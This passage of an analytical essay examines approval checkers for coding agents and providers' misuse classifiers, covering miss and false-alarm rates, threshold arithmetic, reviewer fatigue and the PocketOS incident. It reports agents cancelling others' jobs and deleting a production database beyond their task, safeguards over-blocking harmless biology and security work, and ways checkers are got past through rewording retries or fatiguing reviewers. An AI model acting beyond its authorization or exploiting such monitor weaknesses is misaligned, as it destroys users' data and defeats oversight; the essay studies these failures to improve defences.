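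A more capable checker model didn't help. When Yang and colleagues sent the same requests to a stronger model from the same company, misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 for Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, had refused to answer all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False alarms rose from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 authorized actions, so the change had the same effect as a much lower threshold.

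Giving the models more facts about the targets didn't lower the miss rate, at least on its own. In a shared procedure that nine models could run, the average miss rate was 58% when they saw only the request and commands. It was 62% when they also saw the output of earlier commands, and 59% when they saw all of that plus each target's owner and status.

### The rule that nobody stated

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool outputs. Even when told that a job belongs to Sam, a checker can't determine whether the agent may cancel that job without also being told that Alex meant only Alex's own jobs.

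Suppose two users type the same request to clear stale jobs. One wants all of them cleared, and the other assumes the agent will leave colleagues' jobs alone, but their agents propose the same command. The checker receives identical text in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is one however capable the model is. Both commands get the same score, and any threshold blocks both or neither.

Damage still matters in such a case. If half of these users mean only their own jobs, a question costs $2, and a wrong cancellation costs $200, the system should ask every time. A low threshold can make it ask, but only the user's answer shows which jobs they meant. A well-calibrated checker would at least have rated these actions as uncertain. The Codex reviewer instead rated most of the out-of-scope actions as authorized, in effect treating the user's silence as permission.

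Yang and colleagues then added the missing rule to each request. One such statement allowed the agent to delete only artifacts in the development area that belonged to Alex and to the authentication component. The three checkers judged the same recorded actions again:

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
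| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The range for Codex covers two runs, and its drop in false alarms was just short of statistical significance. Random variation is large. When Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 actions three times without the scope statement, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. The improvement is far larger than this variation. Misses and false alarms also fell together, which moving a threshold can't achieve.

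Facts about the targets became useful once checkers also had the scope rule. In the common procedure, stating the scope cut misses from 58% to 9%. Adding the earlier tool outputs cut them to 2%, and adding current owners and statuses cut them to 1%. Checkers need both the rule and the facts to judge job cancellations, because a cancellation command may contain only an identifier, and a checker can't apply the rule without information about who owns the job. With the rule alone, models still missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations, compared with 4% when they also had the tool outputs.

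A one-sentence statement of scope from the user reduced the base rate of unauthorized actions as well as the miss rate. When all three products repeated the 128 tasks with the scope stated, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. In the original runs, between 13 and 54 tasks per product had ended with an unauthorized change.

These are best-case results, because Yang and colleagues took the statements from the answer key. A real user would have to think of the rule beforehand. They did not test incomplete or mistaken rules, or measure how often an agent would have to ask.

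### Why the makers report lower rates

Anthropic's 17% miss rate and AmPermBench's 81% are compatible because they describe different actions. Anthropic's 52 dangerous actions came from real sessions, and someone had to recognize each one as an overreach before it could be included, so the set probably leans toward obvious cases. AmPermBench puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side and leaves out the rule that separates them. More than a third of its actions also bypassed the checker.

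False-alarm rates depend on the workload for the same reason. Most commands in ordinary traffic are so routine that any checker would approve them, while the safe actions in AmPermBench closely resemble the dangerous ones. Yang and colleagues found this difference within their own study. Codex blocked 0.7% of authorized actions on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking and messaging tasks that contain planted instructions, compared with 10% on the operations tasks. Claude Code blocked 12% on AgentDojo and 37% on the operations tasks.

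An operator's own miss rate will depend on how people there phrase their requests. For example, if a fifth of the dangerous actions cross limits that people left unstated, and the checker misses 80% of those and 17% of the rest, it misses about 30% overall.

### Codex's ratings as a consequence-weighted rule

Because Codex's reviewer rates authorization and risk separately, its ratings show a consequence-weighted rule in operation. Yang and colleagues published both ratings for the 84 out-of-scope actions:

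| Reviewer's rating | Approved, original request | Blocked, original request | Approved, scope stated | Blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized | 74 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Poorly authorized, medium risk | 3 | 0 | 16 | 14 |
| Poorly authorized, high risk | 0 | 7 | 0 | 46 |
| Authorization not rated, high risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

With the original requests, the weighting hardly mattered. The reviewer rated 74 of the 84 actions as authorized and approved all 74. If Codex had blocked everything with a low authorization rating, whatever its risk, it would have caught only three more actions.

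When the scope was stated, the reviewer recognized 76 of the 84 actions as poorly authorized. It blocked all 46 that it rated high risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium risk. In 15 of those 16 approvals, the reviewer mentioned in its written reason that the action was reversible, limited or small.

The approvals are consistent with OpenAI's policy, which requires user authorization for high-risk actions but not for medium-risk ones. A rule that allows more doubt when the possible harm is smaller can be expected to approve some unauthorized actions, and most of these may have done little harm.

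Yang and colleagues nevertheless count the approvals as errors, and the threshold rule mostly supports them. If an action is 90% likely to be unauthorized, letting it run minimizes expected loss only if the average damage is less than a ninth of the cost of a false alarm. If a false alarm costs $2, that limit is 22 cents, and restarting a colleague's canceled job would usually cost more. The argument depends on what probability a low rating corresponds to. The published table covers only out-of-scope actions, so it doesn't show how often the reviewer gives authorized actions a low rating.

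Blocking every poorly authorized action would have cut the misses with stated scope from 22 to 6 of 84. But users never mention most of the small steps in a task, such as deleting a temporary file, and a reviewer that stopped all of them would be unbearable. A better rule would base the amount of doubt to accept on the possible damage when the user has said nothing, but treat an explicit restriction such as "only artifacts owned by Alex" as a hard limit. The user has already made that decision, and the reviewer's estimate of the damage may be wrong.

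### Rules written in advance

An operator could also write one set of rules for all tasks. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested this with 24 models on 2,643 synthetic tool calls. Most of the models were "decision models", which return a probability for each question instead of generating text. Each model judged every call against rules such as "permanently deletes data", and a probability of 0.5 or higher counted as a match. Beno's company sells an approval product for agents.

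Given a one-sentence definition of each rule, the eight best models detected 85% to 90% of the hazards. They wrongly matched an individual rule 1.2% to 2.7% of the time, but they interrupted 12% to 32% of harmless actions because every call was checked against 23 rules, any of which could produce a false match. Adding examples and counterexamples to the rules raised detection for all 23 models still available and reduced false matches for 21. Jev 1.14's detection rate rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, while the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%.

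As with the scope statements, both kinds of error fell without a change in threshold. The gains mostly held on 16 new development scenarios, where detection improved on 22 of the 23 models. However, part of the gain comes from how Beno built the test, because the labels follow the fuller version of the rules and some "misses" under the short definitions were reasonable readings of a vague sentence. The study also used one threshold for every rule and did not test others. It therefore shows that clearer rules make a better detector, but not how much a lower threshold would add for rules where a miss would do the most damage.

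A written rule doesn't help if you can't tell from the command what it will do. The command "make clean" runs whatever instructions a project's build file contains, which may delete temporary files or the source code. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool destroys a file, and paired each with a safe version that has the same request and command. A checker that reads only the text can't tell the two versions apart, which is the same problem as with the two users and their stale jobs.

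Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox with no network access, records what it changes, and shows the record to an approval model before making the changes permanent. With Caper, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 35% to 94% for six existing systems. Caper blocked only one of the 102 matched safe tasks. The comparison with Claude Code's auto mode is not quite fair to Anthropic, because the researchers ran auto mode's checker on an OpenAI model. When they gave Caper's approval model predicted effects instead of observed ones, harm fell but false alarms didn't.

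Caper's record would show that a command had canceled Sam's job, even if that wasn't clear from the command's text. It would not show whether Alex had wanted the job canceled.

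## What happens when the strictest detectors are kept for the gravest misuse?

The checkers in coding agents protect a user's systems from an agent's mistakes. Providers of the most capable models also run detectors aimed at users, to stop anyone from getting help with a biological weapon or a serious cyberattack. These detectors are stricter on subjects where misuse could do more damage, so a provider may block a question about virology on weak evidence of bad intent, while it answers most questions about tax law.

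### Why biology and cyberattacks

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two reasons for strict screening in biology. Misuse could be catastrophic, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, could give a malicious user capabilities they couldn't find elsewhere. The second reason matters because blocking an answer prevents little harm if the user can easily get it from another source.

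OpenAI also ties safeguards to what a model can do. According to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking was the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for "High" capability in cybersecurity.

For cyberattacks, Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the detector should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
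| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can better verify users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches | Allow |

The blocks in the third row are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company knows are probably harmless but blocks anyway, to catch more of the harmful ones. Lowering the detector's threshold widens this margin.

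The list of screened subjects reflects more than severity. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* also lists attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers, and some work on building frontier language models. Anthropic argues that others could release a copied model without safeguards, but copying also threatens the company's sales.

### A cheap screen before an expensive one

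Anthropic's detectors for these subjects are called constitutional classifiers. Developers write a list of rules about what a model may and may not help with, use it to generate example conversations, and train a detector on them. The first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this version increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 refusals.

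*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage successor that needs less computation. The first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers the main model already computes while it writes. The researchers estimate that a probe on one 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 operations for each token (a word or part of a word), compared with 8 billion for a small separate model.

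If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate language model examines the conversation. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe's 55% of the weight, and refuses if the result is high enough. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The probe can flag about 110 times for each refusal because users never notice most of those flags. But the second stage can't catch an attack that the probe doesn't flag, so the first threshold has to be low.

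The first stage can also screen for a subject instead of an attack. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of its biology monitor, whose first stage determines only whether a conversation concerns biology. Recognizing a subject is easier than recognizing an attack, so such a filter should miss less, but it also has to escalate harmless conversations about biology, such as students' homework questions.

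Paid testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "serious break" in this table is an attack that answered more than five of them in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give:

| System | Extra computing, relative to the old design | Attempts | Serious breaks | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
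| Old design | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One detector that reads both sides of the conversation | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two language-model stages | 28 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then language model | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and convincing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the computing needed. It also reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from the original 0.38% to 0.05%. But the old design's refusal rate was only 0.073% in the paper's own comparison, so most of the drop may come from a different threshold, different training data or different traffic.

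The evidence on breaks is weaker than the number of attempts suggests. Even if the final system were no more robust than the old design, a result at least this favorable would occur about 15% of the time, and the testers' questions and rewards also changed between rounds. In a separate test on about 7,000 recorded attack conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the best probe alone, with a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

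The biology monitor that OpenAI introduced with its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025 had a 98.7% success rate in tests, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s latest AI models have a new safeguard to prevent biorisks*. OpenAI acknowledged that people may try new prompts after a block, so it kept human monitoring. If each attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of getting through, a user would have an even chance of succeeding within 53 attempts. A provider therefore has to monitor accounts as well as single requests.

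### From a weaker model to a verified account

The original constitutional classifiers stopped the answer. Fable 5 usually sends a blocked request to a less capable model instead, currently Claude Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. The user sees a notice and still gets an answer.

Answering flagged requests with a weaker model instead of refusing them makes each false alarm less harmful, which justifies a lower threshold under the threshold rule. If a refusal costs the user $2 and a weaker answer costs 20 cents, the provider can accept ten times as many false alarms for each catch. But the benefit of a catch also shrinks, because it now depends on how much less help the weaker model gives.

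*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes similar detectors at OpenAI for cybersecurity, which send a suspicious request to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. After repeated flags, OpenAI may send all of an account's requests there until the user verifies their identity and purpose or the restriction expires.

Counting flags works well against someone who keeps trying to get around a detector, but it also penalizes people whose work triggers more false flags. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of a security engineer's requests and 0.01% of a novelist's. If each makes 100 requests a day, the engineer gets a false flag every day on average, and the novelist gets one every hundred days. An account rule that treats these flags as independent evidence of misuse will soon restrict the engineer.

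OpenAI also trained its GPT-5 models to limit the content of their answers. The company argues that a yes-or-no decision to refuse works poorly in biology and cybersecurity, because a general explanation can be safe when detailed instructions would not be.

Verified access gives known professionals a less restrictive detector. By May 2025, Anthropic was exempting some users from its classifiers after manually checking their organization's legitimacy, their compliance with its policies and their information security. It now runs separate verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI's program, Trusted Access for Cyber, covers authorized defensive work. OpenAI says that approved users get fewer refusals when they analyze malware or test patches, but that its safeguards still block them from stealing credentials or deploying malware.

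Verifying users lowers the share of requests that are malicious, but not the damage a malicious request could do. Suppose one in 1,000 exploit requests from unknown users is malicious, but only one in 100,000 from verified users. Blocking a verified user's request then requires evidence 100 times stronger than blocking an unknown user's. The lower rate no longer holds if an account is stolen, which is a good reason for OpenAI's requirement that verified users protect their accounts against phishing.

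### The effect on biologists and security researchers

A refusal rate of 0.05% is an average over all traffic, and the rate in a single field can be much higher. If biology made up 1% of traffic and received all the refusals, the system would refuse 5% of biology requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate detectors did, although all of them had the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations.

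Fable 5 had a much larger effect. Anthropic launched it with almost all biology queries blocked, and in August 2026 still described it as unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that one research scientist's session triggered the safeguards at "hello". The 5% in the headline is Anthropic's upper limit for sessions of all kinds, so it is a poor measure of how often a working biologist was blocked.

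Security researchers had similar complaints. In ifeng's *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026), Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force said that Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post. Matt Suiche said that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the switch to a weaker model, but he still thought it better to start too strict and loosen the limits later than to do the reverse. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* that OpenAI's detector also flagged tasks such as reviewing how a system stores its passwords and assessing a known flaw in a software library.

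These are individual reports, and people whose work went smoothly had less reason to post. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's score on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% because of its safeguards. A user with automatic switching would probably see a smaller drop, since the weaker model can answer many such questions.

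On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards switched models. The combined rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards switched models on about 15% of the tasks. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much switching lowers the pass rate.

### Detectors that providers loosened or tightened

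Anthropic has published the results of several changes in strictness:

| Change | Effect on misses | Effect on false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025: recalibrated and retrained the first classifiers | Similar robustness on synthetic tests | From a high rate to 0.38% extra refusals |
| June 2026: tightened Fable 5's cybersecurity detector | Blocks one reported technique in over 99% of cases | More flags on routine coding, no figure |
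| August 2026: loosened the biology detector | Still "generally" flags harmful and dual-use requests, no figure | About 85% fewer switches to a weaker model |
| September 2026: revised the cybersecurity detector for Fable 5.1 | Flags essentially all harmful examples in its test | About 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the original paper. All four changes did more than move the threshold. For the biology update, Anthropic rewrote the rules to allow more harmless uses, consulted experts and retrained the detector. Without miss rates from before and after, readers can't tell how much of the 85% came from a better detector and how much from accepting more risk.

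The 60% has a similar problem. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of it to a policy change that lets the new model look for software vulnerabilities, though still not write exploits for them. Some flags that were correct under the old policy would be false alarms under the new one.

The June change is the clearest case of tightening, but Anthropic did not give greater damage as the reason. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model. The company then found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. By Anthropic's account, the misses would therefore have done little additional harm. It still trained a stricter detector and accepted more false alarms while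 working with the government to restore access.

### Did severity set the threshold?

Anthropic used severity mostly to choose which subjects its constitutional classifiers would cover. Cunningham and colleagues chose weapons-related subjects because of the possible harm, but they set the final thresholds to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, which caps false alarms. The same procedure would allow the same share of refusals for a detector of plagiarized essays, although missing a plagiarized essay would do far less damage.

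Severity also affected the threshold for Fable 5. Anthropic says it blocked nearly all biology at launch because misuse could be catastrophic, and that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 attributes the model's "wider safety margin" in cybersecurity to its greater capabilities. Fable 5.1's detector blocks more defensive coding than the detector on the less capable Opus 5.

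SC Media reports that in Anthropic's automated tests, 5.4% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple. Differences in the detectors' training could account for some of the gap.

The adjustment is uneven across fields, however. Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1's underlying model was better at biology than its predecessor but had not reached the company's next risk tier, so the company kept the same biology safeguards. A threshold based on expected damage would change even within a tier. In cybersecurity, Anthropic did widen the margin, although the model remained in the lower tier.

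Some of the strictness also reflects how likely a request is to be malicious. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities but not compiled programs, the form in which most software reaches users. A flaw can do the same damage whether it is found in source code or in a compiled program. Anthropic's reason is that people who search compiled programs are more often attackers, because defenders usually have the source code.

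None of these documents derives a threshold from a probability and a loss, and for catastrophic misuse probably no one could. Suppose blocking all biology requests stops 20,000 harmless requests per million, at a cost of $2 each. Loosening the detector to remove 85% of those blocks saves $34,000 per million requests. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the saving exceeds the expected loss only if loosening the detector raises the chance of a catastrophe by less than about 1 in 29 million over those million requests. A test with a few thousand attacks could not detect such a small difference, but a provider can measure a 0.1% refusal rate in an afternoon. A provider that widens its safety margin could still run both thresholds on the same attacks and the same harmless requests, and publish how many more attacks the wider margin stops.

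## What do false alarms cost, and when is it better to limit the damage?

Most of the calculations so far assigned every false alarm the same cost, usually $2. They left out how a false alarm affects the way users respond to later ones. Someone who has just approved thirty harmless commands may not read the thirty-first, and some users get tired of the prompts and turn them off.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

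In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test of whether people block dangerous commands in permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and Claude Code's approval checker blocked 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat.

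Anthropic sells the checker, and the study's design probably made people look worse than they are. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted a database. Some of the decline may also reflect which testers remained, since those who approve everything unread reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers got that far or whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. Even so, people could do several times better than 13.6% on their own code and still miss about half.

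The checker blocked 800 commands that testers approved. Testers blocked only six (5%) of the 116 commands the checker missed, compared with 15% of the ones it blocked, so having a person review only the commands it allowed would have added almost nothing.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, got a much better result from people with no software background, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. They had good reason to keep reading the prompts, because the session was short, the prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions should have been refused.

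A second group in Yan's study saw only ten prompts, because a model had already approved eight harmless actions. The group should have refused seven of them, but it blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no more than the group that saw 18 prompts. Removing false alarms therefore didn't visibly improve attention over a session this short. If fatigue explains the decline in Anthropic's study, it may take dozens of prompts to set in.

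### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospitals have studied the problem for longer. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units over 31 days. There were 2,558,760 alarms, of which 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. Specialists checked 12,671 alarms for irregular heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Even among the 168 correct alarms for one dangerous fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

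Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died after repeated low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* measured the effect on nurses at a children's hospital. Researchers filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours and timed how long they took to respond to potentially critical alarms when no clinician was in the room. They compared these times with the number of alarms needing no action that the same patient had set off in the previous two hours:

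| Earlier alarms that needed no action | Response time, intensive care | Response time, general ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The sample was too small to adjust for how ill the patients were or how busy the nurses were. The nurses may also have been reasoning correctly, since an alarm is weaker evidence of trouble when the patient's monitor has already gone off 80 times for nothing. On the general ward, only 1% of the alarms for a patient's condition called for any action. A patient who does need help waits longer whether the delay comes from fatigue or sound judgment.

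A later study by some of the same researchers also suggests that nurses use judgment. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes and to others in 10.4 minutes. Evidently, nurses can still respond quickly when an alarm makes the severity obvious. But response times also rose by 15% for every hour of the shift, which looks more like ordinary tiredness.

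Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined 1.27 million computer reminders to 112 clinicians about care such as vaccines and cancer screening. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per patient visit. Repeated reminders for the same patient also lowered acceptance, but acceptance of newly introduced reminders didn't decline over the following months. This suggests that receiving too many alerts at once, or the same alert repeatedly, reduces acceptance more than long exposure does. Earlier studies disagree about whether the number of alerts matters.

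### When a more sensitive detector stops fewer dangers

When a detector asks a person to review the actions it flags, a dangerous action is stopped only if the detector flags it and the person rejects it. Suppose one detector flags 99% of dangerous actions but raises so many false alarms that its reviewer rejects only 5% of the dangerous actions it flags. Together they stop about 5% of dangerous actions. Another detector flags only 85%, but its reviewer sees few prompts and rejects 17% of the dangerous actions it flags. Together they stop about 14%, nearly three times as many.

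This pairing is hypothetical. The 5% and 17% come from Anthropic's study, but nobody has tested these two detectors with real reviewers. The result of one combination can be calculated from the study's counts. If the checker had asked the testers about the 937 commands it would have blocked, and they had made the same decisions, the pair would have stopped 137 of 1,053, or 13%. They might have stopped more if the prompt had included a warning.

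A declining catch rate also changes the threshold rule. Let k be the cost of an interruption, D the damage from a dangerous action, and h the chance that the reviewer rejects a dangerous action when asked. Let δ be the amount by which each extra prompt lowers the reviewer's later catch rate, and q the chance that another dangerous action comes up for review later in the session. An extra prompt costs k immediately and δ × q × D in later misses. If the action is dangerous, the prompt prevents h × D on average. So the system should

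**ask when p ≥ (k + δ × q × D) / (h × D)**

Suppose the catch rate starts at 17% and falls by 12 percentage points over 50 prompts, so δ is 0.0024 per prompt. Suppose also that an interruption costs $2 and that one session in 100 contains a later dangerous action.

| Damage from a miss | Threshold with a reviewer who never errs or tires | Threshold with this reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 1 in 10 | 59% |
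| $2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 166 |
| $2 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 6,800 |

The threshold still falls as the damage grows, but with this reviewer it never drops below about 1 in 7,100. Below that level, another prompt would do more harm by making the reviewer less attentive to later dangers than it would prevent now. The bank's threshold for card payments leveled off similarly, because the cost of a false alarm grew with the payment.

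These figures assume that every prompt in a session concerns the same amount of damage, but real sessions mix small and large amounts. If a prompt about a $20 scratch file makes the reviewer less alert to a later $2 million deletion, the lost attention costs about $48 on top of the $2. The prompt can save at most 17% of $20, or $3.40, so the system should never show it. A consequence-weighted threshold avoids such prompts by setting a higher threshold for trivial actions, which leaves the reviewer more attention for serious ones.

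*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a similar reviewer on 125 mostly difficult commands. In one version, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 reviews, then the catch rate drops by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. When the detector sent every command to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64% of commands, 42% of the dangerous ones did. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and that no people took part.

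The simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue. If the detector escalates 88% of routine actions, an attacker who sends 50 harmless commands before a malicious one gets the malicious one approved 40% of the time. If the detector escalates only 26%, the reviewer is still fresh and the attack fails, though a longer run of harmless commands would eventually work.

### Users who switch the prompts off

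Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and takes this as a sign that many click without reading. The approval rate alone is weak evidence for this, because if one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who caught every dangerous prompt and approved the rest would still approve 99.9% of all prompts. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, but they may have many reasons besides danger.

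Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. As of June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had a rule allowing every shell command, and another 43% had rules that allowed nearly as much, such as any command starting with "python".

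Trębacz and colleagues found the same habits inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed a command that starts a second Codex agent with its protections turned off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Weak user review played a part in 105, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. For instance, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can do anything. People rarely write up sessions where nothing went wrong, so these counts don't show how risky automatic approval is.

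Users who turn off prompts may still be watching the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since users can also approve out of fatigue. A tool that learned from those approvals would loosen its threshold when its user had stopped reading the prompts.

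Lowering a threshold can let more dangerous actions through if the extra false alarms lead users to switch off the checker. Suppose a quarter of sessions run without a checker, and dangerous actions are equally common in all sessions. If the checker misses 17% of the dangerous actions in the other sessions, 38% of all dangerous actions go through. A stricter setting that misses 6.6% would lower the total to 30%. But if its extra false alarms pushed the share of sessions without a checker above about 33%, more dangerous actions would go through than before. An operator who tightens a threshold should therefore count how many users switch off the checker in the following weeks.

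### Denial without a prompt

A checker that denies actions automatically doesn't depend on a person paying attention. If it flags 99% of dangerous actions, it stops 99% of them on the first attempt, compared with 5% in the illustration. A false alarm then usually makes the agent retry instead of interrupting a person, so a low threshold is much easier to justify for automatic denials than for prompts.

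False alarms are more disruptive when a task has only one correct method. If the user does want to delete a production table, for example, the agent has no safer alternative, so a false alarm stops the work until someone steps in.

Each retry also gives the checker another chance to miss a dangerous action. If an agent kept rewording the same harmful action, and the checker had an independent 17% chance of missing it each time, the action would get through within three attempts 43% of the time. This is a pessimistic case, since agents often choose something safer after a denial, but the risk explains why both companies limit repeated denials. When Claude Code reaches its limit and asks the user, the user has more reason to be suspicious than the paid testers did, provided the prompt mentions the earlier denials. Salerno and colleagues also suggest letting people reject a whole approach instead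 of one action, so that the agent doesn't look for another route to the same result.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

The nine-second deletion described earlier happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a car rental software startup. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, said that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. In the account that PC Gamer quotes, the agent tried to fix this on its own by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the production database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

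Railway has confirmed the central facts in its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered tokens limited to one project or environment, but its interface didn't make the choice clear.

Customers had 48 hours to undo deletions made through Railway's website, but deletions through its programming interface, which the agent used, took effect immediately. Railway's staff already knew about this gap. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a volume deleted on April 13, an employee had told another customer that the 48-hour window applied only to the website.

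PocketOS at first appeared to have lost its backups too, because deleting the volume made them disappear from the interface. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported. Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disasters. It then extended the 48-hour delay to its API so that an "overeager agent can't wipe out data in a single round-trip" (Railway, 2026).

A detector might have stopped this command, since it contained the word "volumeDelete". But the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, which doesn't show whether the volume held test data or a company's records. A token limited to the test environment would have prevented the deletion even if the detector missed it, and the 48-hour delay would have made the deletion reversible.

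### Reducing the damage and leaving the threshold alone

Some engineers conclude from incidents like this that operators should limit the damage an agent can do rather than adjust the threshold. *Agent Blast Radius*, on tianpan.co, argues that removing permissions an agent doesn't need helps more than improving its guardrails. The operator would give the agent narrow credentials, run it in a sandbox, keep backups it can't reach and delay every deletion.

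The best reason to limit the damage is that it doesn't require predicting anything. A delayed deletion can be undone whether the agent misread an instruction, followed an attacker's, or made a mistake that nobody had thought to test for. The delay doesn't require the user's attention, and if the hosting provider enforces it, it also protects users who have turned off every confirmation prompt.

Limiting the damage also works against attacks that look harmless. In a response to Anthropic's study on his weblog, Simon Willison (2026) agreed that automatic checking is better than constant prompts, but pointed out that 11% of the commands still got past the checker. He described a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some model files before running its tests, using a tool that steals whatever data it can reach. Willison doubts that any checker could recognize the download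 command as dangerous, and would rather find a way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

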